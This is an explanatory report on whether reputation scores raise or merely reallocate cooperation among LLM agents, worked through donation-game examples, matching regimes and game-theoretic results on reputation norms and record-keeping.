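# Do reputation systems raise cooperation among AI agents or only reallocate it?

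## Reputation, matching and what counts as more cooperation

A reputation system collects information about how members of a group have behaved and shows a summary to others who may deal with them later. Buyers on eBay rate sellers, and drivers and passengers on Uber rate each other. Computer scientists have long studied reputation systems for software agents, and these systems now have an obvious use among LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines a platform where agents from different providers buy services from one another and divide up work. The platform's designer may have little control over the agents' objectives, but can still publish how each agent has behaved.

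Publishing agents' records could raise the total amount of cooperation in a population, because an agent may cooperate more when others will see its record. It could also leave the total unchanged and only affect who deals with whom, if cooperative agents use the records to find each other and leave the rest to deal among themselves. A well-rated agent can hardly tell which has happened, since its partners treat it better in both cases.

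### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually study the question in games small enough to work out by hand, most commonly the donation game. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b, where b is greater than c. An agent that defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Each agent therefore gets b − c if both cooperate and zero if both defect. An agent does better by c if it defects, whatever its partner does, even though both agents do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

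In some versions of the game both partners choose at the same time, and in others one agent is the donor and the other only receives. The stakes also vary a good deal. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among LLM agents, sets the benefit b at 5 and the cost c at 1 in a group of nine. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), human donors gave up 6 points to give the recipient 15. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent in a version where the donor can give any fraction from nothing to everything.

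The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which has four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) gives the standard conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means two agents earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game differs from other prisoner's dilemmas in having what game theorists call equal gains from switching. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains the same amount, c, whether or not its partner cooperates, so R + P = T + S.

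That property makes the bookkeeping very simple. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how often two partners cooperate, and adds up their payoffs per round:

$$\pi_1 + \pi_2 = (b-c)(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)$$

Every cooperative act creates b − c, wherever in the population it takes place. Summed over all pairs, this makes the mean payoff per encounter equal to b − c times the cooperation rate, the share of actions taken that are cooperative. Subtracting the payoffs instead gives

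$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (b+c)(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)$$

so within any pair the agent that cooperates less earns more. A cooperative agent can come out ahead in the population only if it meets better partners, or gets better treatment from the same ones.

### Scores and ways of meeting

A reputation score is a summary of an agent's past conduct that agents who have never met it can see. One of the simplest is Nowak and Sigmund's image score. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, the score rises by a point each time someone helps and falls by a point each time they refuse, and others help only those with a positive score. Engelmann and Fischbacher counted only how often a person had and had not helped in their last five turns as donor. More elaborate scores also consider whom an agent refused, so refusing a known defector need not lower its score. Theorists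 prefer these scores because cooperation based on image scores alone tends to be unstable.

How much a reputation score can affect cooperation depends on how agents are matched. In fixed pairs, the same two agents meet every round, so each knows from its own experience how the other has treated it and can cooperate on that basis, which is direct reciprocity. Under random rematching, each agent is assigned a new partner every round. An agent then needs a score or gossip to practise indirect reciprocity, which means cooperating with a stranger because of how that stranger treated others. Under partner choice, agents decide whom to deal with, as in a marketplace or a network whose links they can cut.

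Experimenters can switch between these arrangements without changing the game. In one regime, Lin and colleagues had their agents go through all the pairings repeatedly, so that partners recurred. In another, each pair met exactly once, which left reputation as the only channel. CoopEval, a benchmark for LLM agents by Tewolde and colleagues, compares repeated meetings with reputation among changing partners, and the repeated meetings did much better.

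Assortative matching pairs agents with others of similar reputation more often than chance would. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982), in *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, objected that game theorists tacitly assumed random meetings, which family, custom and social structure make rare in nature. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* models a population in which each individual always cooperates or always defects, and defines an index of assortativity for their encounters. Assortment can arise without agents choosing their partners, for instance when they imitate the same neighbours they play with. *Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes this structural kind from selective assortment, where a player compares a few candidates and picks one.

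A platform can impose sorting too. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), a matchmaker ranked learning agents by their recent cooperativeness and put agents of similar rank into the same game. The rank depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in the last episode in a game called Cleanup, and on how far its return fell below the average in a game called Harvest. Any platform that sorts by score will mismatch agents when the score is wrong, and the Harvest measure looks rather crude, since an agent that was just bad at harvesting would rank as cooperative.

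### Raising and reallocating

A reputation score raises cooperation if a population performs more cooperative acts with the score than it would in the same time without it. The score only reallocates cooperation if the total stays the same but the acts are distributed differently among pairs of agents. A score can also raise the total while changing the distribution, or it can lower the total.

The relevant measure is total cooperation, the number of cooperative acts by the whole population, including any agents left without a partner. The cooperation rate is not an adequate substitute because it divides by the number of actions taken, which a score may well change. The baseline without a score also needs to be defined, because a platform can remove a score by hiding it from the agents, no longer recording what they do, or no longer using it to match them, and these changes may produce different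 baselines.

### One hundred agents

This example has 100 agents, with b = 3 and c = 1. Fifty are the cooperative type and cooperate with probability 0.9, whoever their partner is. The other fifty cooperate with probability 0.1. Every round, the agents form 50 pairs and each agent acts once.

Suppose first that there is no score and that matching is random. Each agent then has an almost even chance of meeting either type. A cooperative agent meets another with probability 49/99, because it cannot meet itself, but the difference from one half is too small to matter here. The 50 cooperative agents perform 50 × 0.9 = 45 cooperative acts and the 50 others perform 50 × 0.1 = 5, for a total of 50. The average partner cooperates half the time, so every agent can expect to receive 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A cooperative agent loses 0.9 by cooperating and nets 0.6, while an agent of the other type loses 0.1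 and nets 1.4. The mean payoff is 1.0, as Nowak's first identity requires, since b − c is 2 and the cooperation rate is one half.

Suppose a matchmaker now uses a score to sort the population completely, so that each type meets only its own. No agent acts any differently, so the count is still 45 + 5 = 50. But a cooperative agent now faces a partner that cooperates nine times in ten, so it receives 2.7 and keeps 1.8, while an agent of the other type receives 0.3 and keeps 0.2. The mean is still 1.0.

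Sorting has tripled the cooperative type's earnings and cut the other type's by six-sevenths, but it has produced no additional cooperation. An operator who looked only at the well-rated agents would see their partners' cooperation rise from 50% to 90% and would probably report a success.

Partial sorting works the same way on a smaller scale. If each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random agent otherwise, the cooperative type earns 0.6 + 1.2r and the other type earns 1.4 − 1.2r. These payoffs are equal at r = 1/3, which is c/b, and the cooperative type earns more above that point. The mean payoff is 1.0 for every value of r.

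Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, distinguishes the dispersion of payoffs (how unequal they are) from their correspondence with conduct (whether those who cooperate more also earn more). Sorting increases both in the example, where it turns a 0.8 advantage for defectors into a 1.6 advantage for cooperators. In Tsvetkova's simulations with steady altruists, steady defectors and conditional cooperators, reputation almost always improved the correspondence. It could increase the dispersion where agents chose their partners and steady defectors were numerous, but it reduced dispersion under random rematching. Her model cannot show whether reputation raises total cooperation, because it assumes that conditional cooperators start out more willing to cooperate when there is a score.

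### Changing one assumption at a time

The result above depends on agents treating all partners alike. Suppose the cooperative type uses the score, cooperating with probability 0.9 towards high scorers but only 0.1 towards low scorers. Under random matching, half its partners are low scorers, so it cooperates half the time on average and performs 25 acts. The other type still performs 5, so the total falls from 50 to 30.

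A cooperative agent still receives 1.5 but now spends only 0.5, so its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Agents who act on the score gain by doing so and have reason to favor it, even though the population's mean payoff has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6.

With sorting added, cooperative agents no longer meet any low scorers, so they never withhold cooperation, and the total returns to 45 + 5 = 50. That is 20 acts, or two-thirds, more than under random matching with the same score, but no more than with no score at all. An experimenter who keeps the score switched on throughout and varies only the matching will find a large and real gain, but sorting only reverses the loss that the score caused.

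Exclusion creates a different problem, because it can raise the cooperation rate while reducing the number of cooperative acts. Suppose the cooperative agents refuse to interact with low scorers, who then find no partners at all, not even each other. Only the 50 cooperative agents still act, and they cooperate 90% of the time. The cooperation rate rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of cooperative acts falls from 50 to 45 because the low scorers no longer contribute their five.

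| Situation | Cooperative acts | Cooperation rate | Payoff, cooperative type | Payoff, other type | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conduct towards all, random matching | 50 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Same conduct towards all, sorted | 50 | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cooperation withheld from low scorers, random matching | 30 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cooperation withheld from low scorers, sorted | 50 | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
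| Low scorers shut out | 45 | 90% | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The mean payoff in the last row includes all 100 agents. Averaging only the agents still trading would give 1.8, which would look like the best result in the table.

### Five effects

People usually recommend reputation systems for their incentive effect, which is that an agent cooperates more because its own action will go on record. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) compares a reputation to an asset that its owner can put up as collateral. If the prospect of a record lifted the less cooperative type from 0.1 to 0.3, the total in the example would rise from 50 to 60 under both random and sorted matching, so cooperation would increase rather than only be reallocated. The effect is limited, however, because an agent needs a reputation only as good as the most profitable one. Among Engelmann and Fischbacher's subjects, the most profitable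 score was four helpful acts out of five, and people with public scores became less likely to help once they were above it.

The conditioning effect is agents' response to a partner's score, and its sign depends on how they treat partners they know nothing about. In the example, agents gave strangers the benefit of the doubt, so the score could only reduce cooperation, and it did so by 20 acts. Suppose instead that the cooperative type were wary, cooperating with probability 0.1 with strangers and 0.9 with proven high scorers. The population would then produce 10 cooperative acts without a score and 30 with the score and random matching. Agents behave identically under the score in both cases, but the 30 acts are 20 fewer than without a score in the first case and 20 more in the second.

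*CoopEval* (2026), the paper on the benchmark mentioned above, hints at which story fits LLM agents. The models it tested cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history yet. This is one pattern from one benchmark, but where it holds, showing agents more history will not necessarily increase cooperation, even among agents with good records.

Incentive and conditioning effects often oppose each other, because fear of a bad record raises cooperation while the punishment that creates the fear lowers it. If agents are matched at random and the cooperative ones withhold cooperation from low scorers, the less cooperative agents would have to raise their cooperation rate from 0.1 to 0.5 to bring total cooperation back to its level without a score (25 + 25 = 50). This assumes that the cooperative agents would still count them as low scorers.

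The sorting effect changes who meets whom but not how each agent behaves. It changes the total number of cooperative acts only when combined with another effect. In the example, sorting recovered 20 acts because agents were already conditioning their behavior on scores.

Reputation can also change how many encounters each agent gets, which is the participation effect. This lowered the total number of cooperative acts when the low scorers fell idle, but it could raise the total if high scorers took on enough of the lost encounters. Each high scorer would need about 1.1 encounters per round to bring the total back to 50. If they took on all the lost encounters and had two per round, there would be 90 cooperative acts. The outcome therefore depends on whether high scorers have spare capacity and whether there is demand for the extra encounters. A program that can run many copies of itself may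 have plenty of capacity.

The composition effect is slower and works by changing which agents or strategies survive, are copied or get deployed. Under random matching the less cooperative type earns more, so users who copy the highest earners will spread it. If ten agents switch to it, the population has 40 more cooperative and 60 less cooperative agents, and performs 42 cooperative acts. Under full sorting the more cooperative type earns more, and ten agents switching to it gives 60 and 40, and 58 acts. Sorting can therefore raise total cooperation substantially by the hundredth round even if it had no effect on the total in the first. Tewolde reports a decline in cooperation through selection among LLM agents. With no cooperation mechanism in place, simulated selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model in the population that sometimes cooperated, and average performance fell from 0.072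 to 0.021 on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

It is debatable whether a gain should count as raising cooperation if it comes from a change in which agents make up the population. The fairest comparison starts two identical populations, one with a reputation score and one without, and reports turnover separately from changes in conduct. The result also depends on where the population's boundary is drawn, because an agent that loses its customers in one marketplace may move to another and reduce cooperation there.

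### When payoffs do not add up

In the donation game, sorting does not change the mean payoff because each cooperative act is worth b − c no matter who receives it. In many real dealings, the value of an act does depend on who receives it. Two agents who both work carefully on a joint project may produce more than twice what one careful agent adds, or the second agent's care may be largely wasted.

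Hold the number of cooperative acts fixed and sort the population. Mixed pairs, with one cooperator and one defector, become rarer; pairs in which both cooperate and pairs in which both defect become more common by equal amounts. In the example both partners cooperate in 25% of pairs under random matching. Under sorting they do so in 81% of the pairs of one type and 1% of the other, which averages 41%. The mean payoff therefore changes by

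$$0.16 \times (R + P - S - T)$$

and the bracket is zero in the donation game, by equal gains from switching. Now add a bonus of 0.5 to each agent when both cooperate, so that R is 2.5 where it was 2. The bracket becomes 0.5, and sorting lifts the mean payoff from 1.125 to 1.205, with 50 acts both times. The payoffs in Tsvetkova's simulations (R = 5, P = 2, T = 8, S = 0) go the other way. The bracket is −1, and sorting this population would cost it 0.16 per agent, from 3.75 to 3.59. That is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with nothing exotic about it.

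The loss can be much larger where a single cooperator is enough. *Coopshift* (2026), which tests cooperation in LLM agents, includes a volunteer's dilemma in which everybody receives the full benefit if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer bears the full cost. If the same 100 agents play a two-player version under random matching, at least one partner volunteers in 75% of pairs. After sorting, the figure falls to 59%, even though the number of volunteers is the same. Sorting pairs willing agents with each other, which duplicates their effort, and leaves most unwilling agents in pairs that get nothing.

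Even the level of cooperation can be misleading in such games. Nowak also studies games in which T + S is greater than 2R, so two players who take turns cooperating while the other defects earn more than two who always cooperate, with half as many cooperative acts. Outside the donation game, the number of cooperative acts and the total payoff measure different things, so a study ought to report both.

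### A comparison that separates the effects

Most experiments on indirect reciprocity let participants respond to others' reputations and build their own at the same time. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that many studies assume everyone learns the outcome of every interaction. Engelmann and Fischbacher point out that when an agent helps a partner with a good reputation under these conditions, nobody can be sure whether it was rewarding the partner or investing in its own reputation.

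An experiment could separate these effects by varying three things: whether an agent sees its partner's score, whether its own actions are recorded, and whether matching is random or based on scores. The first two must be set for each agent individually. If scores were hidden from everyone and nothing else depended on them, being recorded would have no consequences, and there would be no incentive to measure. An agent that is recorded but can't see its partner's score must therefore have its own score visible to future partners. When actions are not recorded, the scores shown to agents or used for matching must come from an earlier phase and stay fixed.

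Here is what the 100 agents would do in the eight conditions, if recording lifts the less cooperative type from 0.1 to 0.3 and a visible low score makes the cooperative type drop from 0.9 to 0.1:

| Cooperative acts per round | Random matching | Sorted matching |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden, own action unrecorded | 50 | 50 |
| Score hidden, own action recorded | 60 | 60 |
| Score shown, own action unrecorded | 30 | 50 |
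| Score shown, own action recorded | 40 | 60 |

The full reputation system with random matching produces 40 acts, 10 fewer than the bare population. With sorting, it produces 60, 10 more than the bare population, and the whole gain comes from recording. But an experimenter who ran only the bottom row would credit sorting with a gain of 20. These figures follow from invented probabilities and serve only to show how much the answers can differ when the agents are the same.

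Engelmann and Fischbacher tested random matching with people. In each session, half of the 16 participants had public scores and half had private ones, and the two groups swapped after 40 of the 80 periods. When donors could see the recipient's score, they helped 74% of the time if their own score was public and 37% if it was private. When they couldn't see it, the figures were 69% and 32%. Having a public score therefore raised helping by 37 percentage points in both cases, while seeing the recipient's score raised it by about 5. Donors who saw scores helped high scorers more often than low scorers, but these responses nearly cancelled out in the average. On this evidence, the incentive to maintain a good public score raises total cooperation, while conditioning help on the recipient's score mostly reallocates it.

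The 37-point difference may overstate the effect of public scores, however. Participants knew from the start that they would have a public score for half of the session, so they could save all their helping for that half, and 20 of the 80 helped only then. People who had never heard of a score might have helped more than 32% of the time, the rate in the fully private condition. A clean baseline needs a separate group with no scores at any point.

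*SODE* (2026) partly addresses this question for LLM agents. It includes episodes with no reputation cues, episodes that show the opponent's score, and choices made in public or in private. Reasoning models cooperated more in public than in private at most score levels. Cooperation also rose with the opponent's score, more steeply among reasoning models (a gradient of 0.532) than among instruction-tuned ones (0.372). The gradient measures how strongly cooperation depends on the opponent's score, but it doesn't show whether total cooperation rises. Testing that would require averaging cooperation over the scores that agents in a real population would have, then comparing the result with the 60% cooperation that reasoning models showed without cues.

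Every condition should also run with fixed pairs, formed at the outset either at random or by score. Agents in fixed pairs soon know their partners from experience, so the cooperative type can withhold cooperation from a bad partner without a score. A public record also adds little incentive, because the only agent whose response matters saw the action itself. If being remembered by one partner worked as strongly as being on record, all four rows of the table would settle at 40 acts under random matching and 60 under sorting. The score would then matter only when pairs are formed. A reputation system that looks valuable among strangers may therefore have an effect that lasting partnerships would produce without it, and an experiment without fixed pairs cannot detect this.

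Partner choice does not fit neatly into the table, because the agents sort themselves and can leave some agents without a partner. The experimenter therefore has to count acts over the whole population, including idle agents. To isolate the effect of sorting, the experimenter can record which pairs form when agents choose their partners, then impose the same pairs on a second copy of the population that sees no scores and leaves no record. This is impossible with people, who cannot take part twice as the same newcomer, but with software agents it mostly takes more computing time and enough repeat runs to average out the randomness in a language model's behavior.

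## Theory: when a shared record changes behaviour

The 100-agent example treated each agent's conduct as fixed. Game theorists study how self-interested agents can be expected to behave, and which strategies last when the profitable ones spread. This matters for total cooperation because a score that only reallocates cooperation today, or even reduces it, may still determine which strategies survive.

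### Three thresholds

Much of the theory can be summarised in three inequalities, each comparing a probability with c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. Nowak (2006) derives all three in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* by modelling a cooperative strategy against one that always defects.

In fixed pairs, let w be the probability that the same two agents meet for another round, so that a partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The cooperative strategy here is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever its partner did last. Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c every round. A defector gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defectors therefore can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players if

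$$\frac{b-c}{1-w} > b, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad w > \frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the 100-agent example, this means more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again, or partnerships that last more than 1.5 rounds on average.

Among strangers, let q be the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation. Cooperators now help everyone except partners they know to be defectors. They earn b − c from each other, while a defector gets b from a cooperator only if the cooperator doesn't know its reputation, which has probability 1 − q. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors if b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b. Multiplying the fixed-pair payoffs by 1 − w gives the same expressions, with w in place of q.

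The condition for assortment needs no reciprocity at all. Let a be the excess chance of meeting one's own type, so that an agent meets its own type with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. If a share x of the population cooperates with everyone and the rest never cooperate, the two types earn

$$\pi_C = ab + (1-a)bx - c, \qquad \pi_D = (1-a)bx$$

The difference is ab − c, so cooperators earn more whenever a > c/b. Nowak takes this version from a model of relatives, but the calculation does not require kinship, and a matchmaker that sorts by score can produce the same a.

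The share of cooperators, x, drops out of the assortment condition, so a handful of cooperators can spread through a population of defectors. It doesn't drop out of the other two. Nowak notes that a population of defectors is always stable against tit-for-tat, and the same holds for reputation among strangers. From his payoffs, cooperators out-earn defectors among strangers only if

$$x > \frac{c\,(1-q)}{(b-c)\,q}$$

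With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators need to make up 75% of the population at q = 0.4 and 33% at q = 0.6. Both values of q satisfy q > c/b, the condition under which reputation can protect existing cooperation. Meeting that condition does not mean reputation will create cooperation.

### Fewer acts now, more acts later

In a group of 100 agents, half always defect and half help anyone they don't know to be a defector. Without reputations (q = 0), the cooperators help everyone and perform 50 acts per round. At q = 0.6, they still help each other but refuse 60% of the defectors they meet, so the total falls to 35. At first, this conditioning effect only reduces cooperation.

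Reputations reduce the number of acts in the first round, but they also raise cooperators' payoffs and lower defectors'. At q = 0.6 a cooperator earns 0.8 per round and a defector 0.6, so if agents copy the better earners, the population drifts towards 100 acts. Without reputations the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5, so it drifts towards zero. A one-round experiment would therefore show reputations reducing the total by 15 acts, while one that ran until strategies settled would show them adding 100. At q = 0.4 the total drops to 40 immediately and keeps falling, because defectors still earn more (0.9 against 0.7).

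Sorting involves no such initial loss. In the 100-agent example, it left the total at 50, but the cooperative type earned more than the other once a (written r there) exceeded 1/3. Neither type in that example always cooperated or always defected, but the difference between them scales the payoff gap without changing the threshold. If operators keep replacing low earners with copies of high earners, the total rises from 50 towards 90 at a = 0.5 and falls towards 10 at a = 0.2.

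This route to a higher total requires continued sorting and a fairly accurate score, and a platform might not supply either. Sorting has to continue after the cooperative type has taken over, because under random matching the other type again earns 0.8 more. Accuracy matters because errors in the score reduce a. If the two types are equally common, and a matchmaker sorts perfectly on scores that misclassify a fraction e of agents, then a equals (1 − 2e)², which falls below 1/3 once e exceeds about 21%.

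### What a score adds to a lasting partnership

Suppose a tit-for-tat player in a fixed pair can also look up its new partner's score, and refuses in the first round if it knows the partner to be a defector. A defector now collects its one-off b with probability 1 − q. Working through the same comparison as before gives

$$1 - (1-w)(1-q) > \frac{c}{b}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the partner knows about the defector in advance, that the two meet again, or both. If w alone exceeds c/b, the inequality holds even without a score.

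A score adds little in such a pair. Two tit-for-tat players already cooperate in every round, so a score can't add any cooperative acts. When tit-for-tat meets a defector, the score cuts the number of cooperative acts from one to 1 − q. A score also lowers the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to earn a higher payoff than defection, but the reduction is only large enough to be useful where partnerships are short. Adding a score with q = 0.5 lowers that share from 5.6% to 2.6% at w = 0.9, and from 75% to 21% at w = 0.4.

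There are exceptions. A score could take the place of a first cooperative act between agents too wary to make one, or make up for a bad memory. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated both kinds of reciprocity on simple networks and found that direct reciprocity won out as long as agents remembered their partners properly. When memory was flawed, strategies based on indirect reciprocity could take over and support cooperation. An LLM agent that begins every session with an empty context also lacks a reliable memory of its partner, even if that partner never changes.

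### Image scoring and the leading eight

Under image scoring, the rule that Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998, a cooperator that refuses to help a defector also lowers its own score, so a low score does not always identify a defector. The condition q > c/b does not account for this, because it assumes that anyone who knows an agent's reputation knows whether the agent is a defector.

Suppose that keeping a good image score is worth V to an agent in future help. If V is more than c, the agent should help everyone, including defectors. If V is less than c, it should help no one. Helping only those with good scores is optimal only when V equals c, and then the agent has no reason to prefer it to any other strategy. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's main objection to image scoring, in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), is that agents therefore never have a strict incentive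 to follow it.

Another problem, according to *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, is that some agents help defectors in order to protect their own scores, which undoes the discrimination that limits defection. Cooperation in the models therefore tends to rise and fall in cycles. Despite this instability in theory, people in experiments still act on reputations by rewarding generosity.

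The repair is to judge an act in the light of the recipient's standing. Under stern judging, which Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found emerging from simulated selection among norms, an agent earns a good reputation by helping the good or refusing the bad, and a bad one by doing the opposite. Refusing a defector now saves c and protects the agent's name, so the incentive is strict. The older standing rule also looks at the donor's own reputation:

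| What the donor does | Image scoring | Stern judging | Standing, if the donor was good | Standing, if the donor was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | bad | good | good |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa paired 16 rules for how to act with 256 norms for how to judge, and looked for pairs that kept cooperation high in the donation game and that no rival way of acting could invade. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight met both conditions, and these are known as the leading eight. All eight treat helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad, and all let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without penalty. They differ on how to judge helping a bad recipient, and on what a bad donor should do when it meets another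 bad agent. If everyone adopts one of them, the cooperation rate approaches 100%, according to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to games beyond the donation game. A cluster of 1,024 stood out as both very cooperative and very stable. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good agents and defect against bad ones, and observers rate an agent as good if it follows the group's own rule and bad if it doesn't. Only two of the leading eight belong to the cluster. When error rates are very low, only one of the eight, L2, is stable in every two-player dilemma the paper considers.

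Under L2, agents in bad standing are supposed to make amends by cooperating. If two agents are both in bad standing and one defects instead, the defector gains 3 at once in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. But it stays in bad standing and has to give up 1 in the next round to recover, so it earns 2 over the two rounds. If it had cooperated straight away, it would have earned 2 in each round, or 4 in total.

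Peña and colleagues attribute the success of these systems to sorting, in which agents can direct cooperation towards others who follow the same rule. In this report's terms, that is conditioning, since the agents still meet at random. When nearly everyone is in good standing, agents rarely refuse anyone, and the threat of reallocation keeps total cooperation close to its maximum because any agent that defected would lose cooperation to others.

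### Records among strangers

Biologists usually test a list of strategies against each other, while economists ask which outcomes could be equilibria. An outcome is an equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy.

Kandori's 1992 work on community enforcement covers strangers with and without shared records. Without records, a cheated agent can start defecting on everyone, and its victims then do the same. The prospect of this contagion deters the first defection. The arrangement is fragile because a single agent that defects no matter what would set off the contagion anyway, leaving the others no cooperation to protect by behaving well. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that if a few players might be irrational, communities need sanctions aimed at particular individuals, which require a lot of information and communication. In very large populations,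 Wolitzky sees two ways to support cooperation: repeated meetings between the same partners, or a central source of information about whoever an agent meets.

Kandori also showed that labels can sustain cooperation if each update takes both partners' labels into account. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, find that it is enough to record less information, only what an agent did and what its partner did to it. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other, and both sides defect when either is in bad standing. An agent then loses its good standing if it defects against a cooperator but not if it defects against a defector, and agents in bad standing can earn good standing back.

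A record of the agent's own acts alone is a different matter, because it puts justified and unjustified defections in the same column. Whether such a record can support cooperation depends on the payoffs, and in particular on whether defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In the notation of the previous section, that means

$$R + P - S - T > 0$$

This is the same quantity that determined whether sorting raises the mean payoff. In the donation game it is zero, so when records show only an agent's own past actions, cooperation can't occur in any equilibrium where agents strictly prefer to follow their strategies. By this demanding standard, the simplest kind of reputation shouldn't work in the game that most researchers use to study reputation.

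Clark and colleagues' 2019 paper studies a rule under which agents cooperate only if both partners have fewer than K recorded defections. If K is too low, recording errors eventually push almost everyone into bad standing, and if it's too high, agents with clean records can defect without penalty. Adding the earlier bonus of 0.5 for mutual cooperation to the donation game is enough to make the rule an equilibrium, but it supports at most 29% cooperators when agents live long and records contain little noise. Since both partners need good records, random matching would then give a cooperation rate of only about 8%. The 2021 paper shows that more elaborate rules can reach full cooperation when the payoffs are favourable enough. Some of these rules require agents with certain records to cooperate even with partners who are about to defect, so that too many agents don't end up permanently in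 bad standing.

These results assume an infinite population, random matching, and newcomers who all start with the same blank record. The positive results also assume long lives and few recording errors. All of them assume that agents can't tamper with their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) instead lets players replace entries in their own records with blanks. It finds that, under a broad class of record systems, players always defect in every strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A related problem arises when agents can abandon an identity altogether.

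### When more honest agents mean less cooperation

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, build a model in which adding honest agents can reduce cooperation. Each player has two encounters, one when young with an old player and one when old with a young player. A player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection, and a temptation payoff above 1 from defecting against a cooperator. The exploited cooperator takes a loss that varies by player. Honest players cooperate unless their partner carries a stigma, which marks anyone who has defected against a cooperator. All other players are strategic and always defect when old, because they have no future encounters to protect.

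If the temptation is below 2, there is one equilibrium, and cooperation rises with the share of honest players. At a temptation of 1.5, no young strategic player cooperates when fewer than a third of players are honest, and all of them do when more than half are. At a temptation of 3, whenever the honest share is between a half and two-thirds, there are three equilibria, in which young strategic players all cooperate, all defect, or split. A population with 50% honest players and full cooperation by the young could then gain honest players and end up in the equilibrium where every young strategic player defects.

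Li and Lukyanov measure cooperation by what young players do when their partners have clean records. Counting the old players too gives a better measure of total cooperation. With 50% honest players and the good equilibrium, 75% of all actions are cooperative. With 60% honest players and the bad equilibrium, about 53% are. Cooperation still falls on this measure, but only because players are assumed to switch equilibria. To switch, they must change what they expect of each other just as the population becomes more honest, and nothing in the model causes that change. In the middle equilibrium, cooperation does fall steadily as honesty rises, but that equilibrium is unstable, since any small shift in expectations moves players away from it. The model is better evidence that honest agents don't guarantee cooperation than that they undermine it.

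Li and Lukyanov also find that randomly erasing stigmas never increases cooperation. Erasure weakens the penalty for defection and doesn't help cooperators, who have no stigma to erase. This result depends on the absence of mistakes. In the models of Clark and colleagues, recording errors also give cooperative agents bad marks, and a rule that tolerated no bad marks would eventually exclude most of them.

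### Who gains from a score

In Tsvetkova's simulations, described earlier, the effect of a score on payoff gaps depended on how agents met. When agents are randomly rematched, she argues, a score makes their behaviour more uniform because defectors can expect to be penalised for defecting, and similar behaviour leads to similar payoffs. When agents choose their partners, cooperators can use the score to cluster together and exclude defectors. In her model, agents who could see reputations chose new partners only from those who had cooperated often enough, and persistent defectors could end up completely isolated.

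She checked the argument against data from nine experiments with people. Under random rematching, reputation narrowed payoff gaps in seven of eight comparisons. Under partner choice, it widened them in only 10 of 23, no more often than expected by chance. In several of those comparisons nearly everybody cooperated, so there was little inequality to find. Most participants also had similar numbers of partners, so the data provide little evidence about marketplaces where a few well-rated sellers get most of the business.

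Payoff gaps between agents are a poor guide to total cooperation. They're equally small whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Wide gaps could mean that a score has moved cooperation towards well-rated agents, but the same gaps would appear if it had also led many others to cooperate while a few still defected.

### From possible equilibria to actual agents

A proof that cooperation can be an equilibrium doesn't show that agents will reach it, and universal defection is also an equilibrium in most of these models. The starting point can matter even when the rule is fixed. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, agents who tolerate a single recorded defection can settle into any of three steady states, and populations that start with better records end up more cooperative.

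*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) shows that a population can come to cooperate but still lose some of the possible total payoff at the start of every partnership. Agents follow a planned sequence of moves with a partner and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. Stable cooperation requires an opening period of mutual defection, so that starting again lowers their payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and patient agents, this period must last at least two rounds. But when successful strategies spread through the population, agents tend to end up with longer openings than they need, because more initial mixes of strategies lead to them.

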